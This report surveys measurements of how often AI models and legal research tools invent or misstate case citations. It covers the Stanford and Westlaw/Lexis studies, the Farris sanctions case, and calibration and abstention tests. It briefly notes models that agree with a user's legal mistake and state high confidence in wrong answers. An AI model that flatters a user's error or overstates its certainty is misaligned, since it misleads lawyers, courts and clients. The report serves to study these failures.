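Dahl and colleagues at Stanford made the first large measurement in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They asked models specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases, from who wrote an opinion to whether two decisions conflict. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they put more than 200,000 queries to each of three models, and the models did worse on more complex tasks. ChatGPT 3.5 hallucinated 69% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. The often-quoted range of 58% to 88%, which Lou and Shin repeat in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), includes GPT-4 at the lower end.

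For some questions, these rates were probably too low. When the researchers asked what a court had held, they asked twice and counted a hallucination only if the two answers disagreed. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of those answers in Westlaw. The researchers had originally labeled 115 of them as not hallucinated, but only 42 were correct.

All of these models are now long out of date. The test also differs from most court filings because the researchers chose the cases. A model drafting a brief can cite any case, including famous ones that appear thousands of times in its training data. Error rates should therefore be much lower in drafting, and the next experiment found that they were.

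### Eight ChatGPT models, 92 prompts

Liu and colleagues collected real filings that contained AI-invented citations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One of the 92 prompts is a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay the court's filing fee. The next sentence is "Cite relevant cases to support the objection", followed by a description of her finances and lawsuit.

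They gave the same prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point: two versions of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, or about eleven per document if each model answered each prompt once. They looked up every citation in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit.

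About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% in the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from November 2025. This rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the comparison probably exaggerates it somewhat, because the best of several earlier versions tends to owe its low measured rate partly to luck.

The newer models cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, while the median for one GPT-4o model was only 105. By Kalai's reasoning, models should make more errors on obscure cases, so GPT-4o's low error rate suggests that it had retained far more case law than GPT-3.5. It is less clear why GPT-5.1 did worse. Obscurity does not obviously explain it, because GPT-5.1's median was higher than that GPT-4o model's.

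Liu and colleagues counted only two of their five kinds of false citation in this experiment: non-existent citations and case name mismatches. The total rate of false citations must therefore be higher, possibly much higher. But the definition would also count a model's ordinary typo as a hallucination. A human-written brief in *Abbey v. United States* made such a typo, giving "216 F.3d 659" for a case at 276 F.3d 659.

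Liu and colleagues do not state whether the models could search the web. The paper lists the models by names such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13", which look like the versions OpenAI offers to software developers. Those versions normally search only if the developer turns search on, so the models probably did not search the web. If so, the 6.57% figure does not apply to ChatGPT with web search.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of their work, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson limit their conclusion to free and low-cost models, which self-represented litigants are most likely to use. But these litigants may write worse prompts than the tidy summaries in the experiment. Lou and Shin suggest, plausibly, that missing facts and mistaken ideas about the law make hallucinations more frequent, though they did not measure citations.

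### Models released since then

No one appears to have published a rate of invented case citations for the major commercial models released since July 2026, with or without web search. In October 2026, Demir still relied on the GPT-5.1 result to argue that newer models had not solved the problem, although OpenAI had by then moved on to GPT-6. The available evidence comes from other tasks and mostly from other countries.

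The most encouraging result comes from *NitiBench+* (2026), which tested 33 models on Thai law and checked whether each statute section they cited exists. The best models almost never invented a section, even when answering from memory. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented few or none. Some small models rarely used the tool, and up to 24% of the sections they cited did not exist.

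Statutes are easier to cite than cases, however, because there are far fewer of them and their sections are numbered in order. Even a wild guess often matches a real provision, so checking only whether the provision exists is a weak test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also checked whether the cited provision supports the claim. Of 5,140 citations by 15 models, only 1.6% were to provisions that do not exist, but 45.2% were to real provisions that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% correct. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi and European data protection law, an open model from OpenAI gave fabricated answers to 24% of the questions, even though it could always answer that it was unsure.

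Demir's own experiment used American case law and recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, but it was a multiple-choice test. When none of the listed holdings was right, the six chat models still picked one between 38% and 86% of the time. This suggests that models still misrepresent cases, but it does not measure how often they do so when drafting.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of models with and without web search. It tested each model in 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, using questions chosen to be hard. Outside programming, it counted a claim as hallucinated if the claim's source did not exist or did not support it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and about 30% with it. These figures are averages over all four fields, and the model is now a year old.

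Together, these results make it likely that the best current models with search rarely invent cases, and more often describe real ones wrongly. Someone could check this with little effort by running the 92 prompts again on this year's models, with and without search. Checking the descriptions too would take more work, because a lawyer would have to read the cases.

### From one citation to a whole document

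One fabricated case is enough to get a lawyer into trouble, so even a rate of 1.23% matters across a whole document. If each citation has a probability p of being invented and the errors are independent, a document with n citations contains at least one invented citation with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the rates Liu and colleagues measured.

| Model | Rate per citation | Expected number in 15 citations | Chance of at least one in 15 | Chance of at least one in 30 |
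|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 3.8 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Best GPT-4o | 1.23% | 0.2 | 17% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.0 | 64% | 87% |

These chances are for an unchecked draft. Doubling the number of citations, as in the last column, nearly doubles the risk for GPT-4o. To keep the risk below 5% for a document with 15 citations, a model could invent no more than about one citation in 300.

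The errors are probably not independent. A brief on an obscure point of law needs obscure cases, so all of its citations are more likely to be wrong than those in a brief on a well-known point. Fan and colleagues also found that hallucinations became more frequent later in a conversation, as early mistakes led to further ones. Liu and colleagues give no figures per document, so it is unknown how much the errors cluster within documents.

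Clustering lowers the share of documents with an invented citation but raises the average number in those documents. Suppose that a fifth of documents are about obscure points on which 25% of citations are invented, and that the rate in all other documents is about 2%. The average rate is still 6.57%. But only about 40% of documents with 15 citations contain an invented one, compared with 64% if the errors were spread evenly, and those documents average 2.4 invented citations instead of 1.5. In the most extreme case, every citation would be invented in 6.57% of documents and none would be in the rest.

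This affects how well a spot check works. If one of 15 citations is fake, someone who looks up three at random will miss it 80% of the time. If five are fake, they will miss all five only about a quarter of the time. A spot check will therefore usually catch a draft like Schwartz's but miss a single fake case in an otherwise sound brief.

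## Where legal research tools with retrieval still go wrong

Lawyers who want something safer than a chatbot can subscribe to a research tool with retrieval. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both launched such tools in late 2023. Researchers tested three of these tools in 2024 and found that 17% to 33% of the answers were false or misleading, depending on the tool.

### From the question to the linked answer

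These tools work in roughly five steps: they turn the question into a search, search the database, select the documents that look most relevant, give them to a language model to draft an answer, and link the answer to its sources. Much of what outsiders know about how these steps fail comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which a team at Stanford and Yale first released as a preprint in 2024. The team could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so they inferred some of the causes of the errors.

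Retrieval can fail because a good search requires some legal analysis. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, which answers from Thomson Reuters's how-to guides for lawyers, retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which a lawyer would have worked out before searching.

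Most retrieval systems look for text that resembles the question, which is not always text about the same thing. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. When they asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case, probably because the plaintiff's name was Luther.

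A document can match the question well and still be the wrong one to rely on, because it comes from another jurisdiction or a later court has overruled it. In an answer about vehicle searches, Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it. For a question about a bankruptcy deadline, the same tool cited a case about tax court deadlines.

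Even with the right document, the model can misstate what it says. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognized users' full rights in what they created in the online game Second Life, but in the cited passage the court was only describing what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced. An answer about *Robers v. United States* stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. The model may also follow its training data instead of the retrieved text, especially when a general rule appears thousands of times in that data and the exception that applies appears only rarely. Quotations can also be wrong, because the model generates them word by word, like the rest of its answer, and the wording can differ from the source unless the software compares the two.

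The last step, linking, can hide an error that would otherwise be easy to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after drafting the answer and left out any decision that Westlaw flags as no longer good law. If so, this safeguard removed citations from the statements that most needed checking.

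Errors at different steps add up. If each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 77% of answers would have no error at any step.

### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law that a good answer would correct. The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand and graded the answers themselves.

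An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. A correct answer without sources, or a refusal to answer, counted as incomplete. To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
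|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |
| **Causes of the hallucinated answers** | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning or reading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

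The causes overlap because one answer can fail in several ways. For comparison, GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to a law librarian's review of the evidence, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026).

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it seldom gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was false nearly half the time. Lexis+ AI mostly had trouble finding the right documents, while Westlaw's tool more often found useful ones and then misread them. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis more than Westlaw.

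Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error. If errors were equally likely in every word, length alone would explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters complained that this was the wrong product. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the researchers had unfairly criticized Ask Practical Law AI using a quotation about AI-Assisted Research, in which Westlaw's head of product management, Mike Dahn, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". But Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. The company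 then gave them access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

LexisNexis objected that the Stanford team had not contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The researchers answered the companies' claims in an interview with Lerner of Law360 Pulse, a legal news service, arguing that a company advertising a system without hallucinations has a responsibility to provide evidence.

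Thomson Reuters also replied to the second version in a post by Dahn, who put the accuracy of AI-Assisted Research at about 90% "based on how our customers use it". He suggested that the study included kinds of questions customers rarely or never ask. In the company's own tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

Unusual questions can explain only part of the gap between 10% and 33%. Dahn did not specify which kinds he meant, but he most likely meant the 52 that asked for simple facts or contained a mistake. Westlaw's tool would have had to fail on all 52 for its error rate on the other 150 to be only 10%. But the tools did best on the questions that contained a mistake.

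Differences in grading may explain some of the remaining gap. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) treats a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer as a separate, low-risk kind of error, while Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination. If the company's graders passed such answers, the two sides were measuring different things.

Magesh and colleagues concede that their figures do not estimate how often lawyers receive false answers in daily use. They wanted hard questions because those are the ones lawyers most need research for, and because the companies had claimed to have solved the problem. Only the companies know what their customers ask.

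A more serious limitation today is the age of the products. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI in March and April 2024 and Westlaw's tool in May. LexisNexis released a new version shortly afterwards, and Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The figures refute the companies' 2024 claims, but they are a poor guide to how the tools perform now.

### What the vendors promise and what they warn

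Magesh and colleagues collected the companies' promises. The warnings and concessions in the table come from the same companies. In 2023, Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, the original maker of CoCounsel, and it now uses the CoCounsel name for its own AI products.

| Company | Promise | Warning or concession |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | "our promise is not perfection" |
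| Thomson Reuters | "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw" | AI-Assisted Research "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" |
| Casetext | "CoCounsel does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'" | "eliminating errors is difficult" (Dahn, for Thomson Reuters) |

The LexisNexis promise and concession are compatible if "hallucination-free" means only that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet that standard. Most customers would probably take the promise to mean more. The researchers warn that such vague claims could expose the companies to false advertising suits.

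Dahn would rather talk about errors than hallucinations, since customers care at least as much about real cases that do not support the answer as about invented ones. Even if only 1% of answers contained errors, he writes, "100% of answers need to be checked". He still thinks the tools are worth having, because they lead lawyers to the relevant decisions faster and the lawyers would read those decisions anyway. That defense is reasonable for a research tool but weaker for a tool that drafts a whole brief, because a lawyer can file the finished draft without opening a single decision.

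### Newer tests

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomized trial of a legal tool with retrieval. Law students completed six realistic assignments, some without AI, some with Vincent AI, a research tool then owned by vLex, and some with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval. The preprint covered 127 students. The published version covers 137, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, the company that now sells Vincent.

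LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview and Vincent both improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments, and that o1-preview improved it more. But the researchers found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, compared with 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI. vLex advertised in its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent hallucinated "even less than human researchers".

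Three against four is no evidence of a difference. Even the gap between Vincent and o1-preview is less certain than it looks. If both were equally prone to errors, and the errors were independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would still occur about 6% of the time. The trial also measured the work students handed in, after any corrections they made, so it is a better guide to a careful user's finished work than to a tool's unchecked draft.

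*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, is the largest recent comparison of American products. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers that three specialized tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without AI gave to about 200 research questions. The specialized tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialized tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment or statute, it said so but still answered from its own knowledge, without the protection of retrieval.

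Graders could give partial credit, so the 80% accuracy score is an average rather than the share of answers that were correct. The scores therefore don't quite support LLRX's conclusion that about one answer in five contains errors.

The setup probably made the test easier than real research. Each question came with an instruction about which jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the most common causes of retrieval failure. On the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, scores averaged 14 points lower, although ChatGPT's did not fall. The study also did not test finding authorities to support a particular argument, which Schwartz asked ChatGPT to do in *Mata* and which anyone drafting a brief needs to do.

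Vals AI's published results include neither Westlaw nor Lexis. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor did so after taking part, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If companies withdraw when they do badly, the published scores will overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

Companies increasingly sell agents, which plan their own searches, read the results and decide what to do next. Colbert (2025), who runs Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel business for litigators, predicted in *Beyond Answers* that agents that "prove their work" would win the market. An agent can correct a bad first search, but it can also choose the wrong tool, misread a result or forget part of the request, and later steps build on the mistake.

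*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in 18 agents on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. An AI judge checked each run, including the intermediate steps, for 27 kinds of error. The best agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89% of its runs.

That figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. For questions with a fixed answer, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. They also counted a broad range of errors, including leaving out a relevant fact. The more useful result is that, among runs that ended in a correct answer, an average of 68% still contained an error about the law and 37% contained an error of process, such as a misread search result. The rate of process errors ranged from 7% to 85% depending on the agent, which suggests that better engineering can prevent many of them. The rate of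 errors about the law varied much less, from 61% to 78%. A lawyer may never notice these errors when asking an agent for a yes or no, but will file them with the court when pasting the agent's reasoning into a brief.

### United States v. Farris

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), three federal appeals judges on the Sixth Circuit dealt with false citations from a Thomson Reuters product. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case, and the trial judge applied an increase under the sentencing guidelines because he had played a leading role. Farris's lawyer, Steven Howe, who was appointed at public expense, filed two briefs against the increase.

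The main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", first made the judges suspicious. Thomson Reuters calls CoCounsel's functions "skills". The brief attributed three quotations to the official commentary on the guidelines and to two earlier decisions of the same court, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. All three sources are real, but none contains the quoted words, and the judges could not find similar wording anywhere else.

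The brief also misrepresented both cases. It said the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. It said the court in *Anthony* had removed an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone. In fact, Anthony had conceded that he directed others, and the court removed the increase because of how the trial judge had counted the people involved.

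On February 23, 2026, the court issued a show-cause order requiring Howe to supply a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. Howe replied on time and admitted the errors. A staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours in the same file, and they prepared the reply brief the same way. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he had never used it this way for an appeal. He had practiced for forty years without being disciplined.

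On April 3 the court thanked Howe for his candor, removed him from the case and ordered that he receive no pay for the appeal. It referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris got a new lawyer, who had to start the briefs again, which delayed his appeal through no fault of his own. The judges said that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe. Citing Magesh and colleagues, they also warned lawyers to learn the risks of a new tool even when it comes from a trusted company.

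Howe may have avoided a fine because, unlike the lawyers in *Mata*, he admitted everything in his first response. The judges still had to investigate the briefs, and Farris still needed new ones.

The case does not show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes. The opinion does not make clear whether CoCounsel retrieved *Washington* and *Anthony* and misread them, or the model took the names from its training data and made up the rest. Every authority in the brief was real, so the brief contained no hallucinations under the narrow definition of the term.

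### What the screen could have shown Howe

The three quotations would have been the easiest errors to catch. Westlaw holds the text of both decisions, so CoCounsel could have searched for each quotation, allowing for small changes in brackets, and marked any it did not find. A tool could also copy quotations from the source instead of generating them with the model.

The mistake about *Washington* would have been only slightly harder to catch. If the screen had shown the case's outcome beside Howe's sentence, he would have seen "upheld" next to "reversed". Westlaw's usual warning flags would not have helped, because they show whether later courts have undermined a decision, not whether a brief describes it correctly.

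The same display would have failed for *Anthony*, because the court did remove the increase. Howe would have needed to see the court's reasons, and preferably the page with Anthony's concession. Software could have shown him those passages, but he would still have had to read them.

The opinion does not describe what CoCounsel displayed, so some of this may have been there already. But a staff member uploaded the documents, and Howe may have seen only the resulting file. If so, he would not have seen a warning on the product's home page, but he would have had six hours to notice a mark on each unchecked quotation in the draft.

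## How a model can show that it is unsure

CoCounsel could have marked the doubtful quotations in Howe's brief by comparing them with their sources. A language model can also signal doubt without looking anything up. Users may see four kinds of signal.

| Signal | Example | What it tells the user about one citation |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes", shown below every answer | Nothing, since right and wrong answers carry the same notice |
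| Hedged wording | "I believe the court held…" | Something, if hedges appear mostly on wrong answers |
| Stated probability | "I am 70% sure that the court held…" | The risk of an error, if the numbers match the results |
| Abstention | "I don't know of a case that supports this" | That the user has to look elsewhere |

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, define as follows. Sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

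ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model supplies 100 citations. It states 95% confidence in 60 of them, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A lawyer who believed the 95% figure would expect three errors among the first 60 citations, but there are twelve.

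A signal can have a low ECE and still not be useful. In the example, 72 of the 100 citations are right. If the model had stated 72% confidence for each, its ECE would be zero, but the lawyer could not tell from the confidences which citations to look up. A second measure, the AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The model in the example scores 0.62, and the one that always states 72% scores 0.5.

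### Hedges and stated probabilities

Models hedge so rarely that a missing hedge is weak evidence that an answer is right. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download. They asked each question twice, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. About three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, so hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance).

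When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise mostly guessed. They hedged their wrong guesses about as often as their wrong answers to questions that included the detail. Sadi and colleagues had set reasoning to off or to its lowest setting and told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works better with some models than with others. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in answers that were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models and more reasoning generally improve calibration, but newer models are not always better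 calibrated than older ones.

The most extreme example of overconfidence comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only 10% of them. Letting the model choose probably widened the gap, because problems it overrates are more likely to pass the 50% threshold. The same could happen when a model drafts a brief, since it also chooses which cases to cite.

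In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested how confident chatbots say they are in their legal verdicts. They turned Indian contract cases into 60 anonymous stories and asked three chatbots for a verdict on each and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and reach a definitive verdict, so some of the confidence may have come from the role.

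### Removing the right answer

Demir tested abstention with CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from American court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often summarize its holding in parentheses. CaseHOLD blanks out this summary and offers the real one alongside four similarly worded ones from other citations. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the real holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

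In one of these questions, the passage cites *In re Bernal* to show that a court should not invent a remedy with hindsight. All six chat models in the test chose a holding about claims raised too late, which belongs to a different case.

The other four models were decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. TypeSafe trains it to give probabilities that match how often it is right, whereas chat models learn largely from what people prefer to read.

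| Model | Type | Accuracy on the standard test | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
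| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Chat | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Chat | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | $0.065 |
| Mistral Small | Chat | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | $0.234 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Chat | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Chat | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | $0.066 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chat | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

Accuracy on the standard test is a poor measure of a model's caution. Gemini and pplx-decider both scored 88%, but when the right holding was removed, pplx-decider picked a wrong one much more often. A low rate of wrong picks can also be misleading, because a model can achieve it by abstaining too often. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, picked a wrong holding in 21.8% of the altered questions, fewer than Jev, but it abstained on 58.1% of the questions that had a right answer.

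Decision models have the advantage that a user can adjust them, for example by treating any answer as an abstention when the model gives "none" a probability above 20%. Their AUROCs for detecting a missing holding ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. But adjusting them did not make them better than Gemini. When Demir set pplx-decider to abstain needlessly as rarely as Gemini did, it recognized 57.7% of the missing holdings, while Gemini recognized 62.2%.

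Chat models can also state a probability, and Demir tested this with GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 questions. The model averaged 91% confidence in its wrong picks on the altered questions. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, while two decision models scored 0.07 and 0.08 on the same questions. Ignoring every answer below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong picks, but finding a cutoff that works requires a set of questions with known answers.

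Calibration also took little computing to teach. Demir trained Qwen3-8B to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions, without telling it the right answers. After 90 minutes on a single graphics card, its ECE had fallen from 0.504 to 0.025, and it chose an answer or abstained about as often as Jev. A firm that can't send client documents to an outside company could run such a model on its own computers.

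### How far the test applies to real research

This test supplied five holdings and a "none" option. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for authority doesn't supply such a list, so the chatbot has to come up with a case, and nothing in the question indicates that there may not be one. Real research might therefore produce more wrong citations than this test did. Choosing "none" is also different from answering "I don't know," because it means that every listed holding is wrong.

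Other features of the test probably made the models do worse than they could have. Demir used the lowest reasoning setting above none and gave the models no search tool. Most of the chat models were their makers' cheaper ones. It is unclear how much additional reasoning would help. *ConfidenceBench* found that it generally improves calibration, but earlier research that Demir cites found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

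The wrong holdings were all real holdings from other cases. In practice, authority can also be missing because a later court overruled the case, or because the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction or never existed.

*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), a test on Taiwanese statutes, suggests that models allowed to abstain in free text may leave out the citation a reader could look up but still make the legal claim. When the prompt permitted abstention, three of the four models named an exact article in only about 5% of their answers. But 85.7% of their other answers still appealed to the law in vague terms, such as "under the relevant provisions". That would reduce the number of fabricated citations without making the advice any more reliable.

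### Requiring two models to agree

Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one. On the 3,720 questions set aside for this comparison, the share of wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, and the cost rose by about 1%. When pplx-decider checked GLM 5.3 Flash instead, the share was 12.8%, still lower than for Gemini alone, and the two models together cost about a ninth as much as Gemini.

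This also creates more work for people. The share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The full workload would be larger, because the person would also see questions that Demir counts as successes, in which the models correctly found nothing suitable or disagreed when the right holding was missing.

The method works because the two models often make different mistakes. When both make the same mistake, their agreement makes a wrong citation look safer than it is. About half of Gemini's wrong citations passed the check this way.

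### How much caution is worth

When a model abstains needlessly, a lawyer has to spend time looking something up, while a wrong citation can lead to a penalty. Demir expresses the difference as a ratio, k. If k is 5, one wrong citation is as bad as five needless lookups. The total harm from using a model is then k × wrong citations + needless lookups.

The percentages for Jev and Gemini translate into these approximate numbers of questions:

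| Error | Jev | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked a holding when none was right (of 1,670) | 503 | 631 | Jev makes 129 fewer |
| Abstained when one was right (of 3,644) | 955 | 153 | Jev makes 802 more |

On these two errors alone, Jev is the better choice if 129 × k is greater than 802, so k must be greater than about 6.2.

This calculation leaves out a third error, picking a wrong holding when the right one was also on the list. Jev made this error about 461 times and Gemini about 364 times, as estimated from their overall accuracy figures. With these errors included, Jev makes only about 31 fewer wrong citations than Gemini, so k has to be around 25 before Jev's caution is worthwhile. This value of k is rough, because a small rounding difference in the published percentages would change it noticeably.

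The agreement rule offers a much better tradeoff, one that nearly every lawyer would accept. Per 100 questions, it removes 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 needless lookups, so it is worth using when k, the harm of a wrong citation relative to a needless lookup, exceeds about 1.1.

The result also depends on how often the right authority is missing, which Demir set at 31%. If that share is m and the models' error rates stay the same, the first calculation gives a break-even k of about 2.9 × (1 − m)/m. That is 2.9 if half of all searches have no good answer, and about 26 if a tenth do. Nobody seems to know the true share, but it is probably high for people like Schwartz, who asked for support for an argument that the court later rejected.

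Demir knows of no estimate of k for legal research. Suppose a lookup costs a lawyer 50 dollars in time, and one wrong citation in twenty leads to a penalty of 5,000 dollars, the amount in *Mata*. The expected penalty per wrong citation is 250 dollars, five times the cost of the lookup, so k is 5 before counting any harm to the client. For a lawyer who reads every case before filing, k is much lower, because a wrong citation only means taking the time to find a replacement. At a k of 10, the best strategy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and a lawyer with that many to look up might as well check them all.

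### How people read the signals

In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues showed participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

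Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording matched the internal probability, people were better at judging the answers. Readers understand hedges, but models seldom put them in the right places, and misplaced hedges only make people warier of all answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate.

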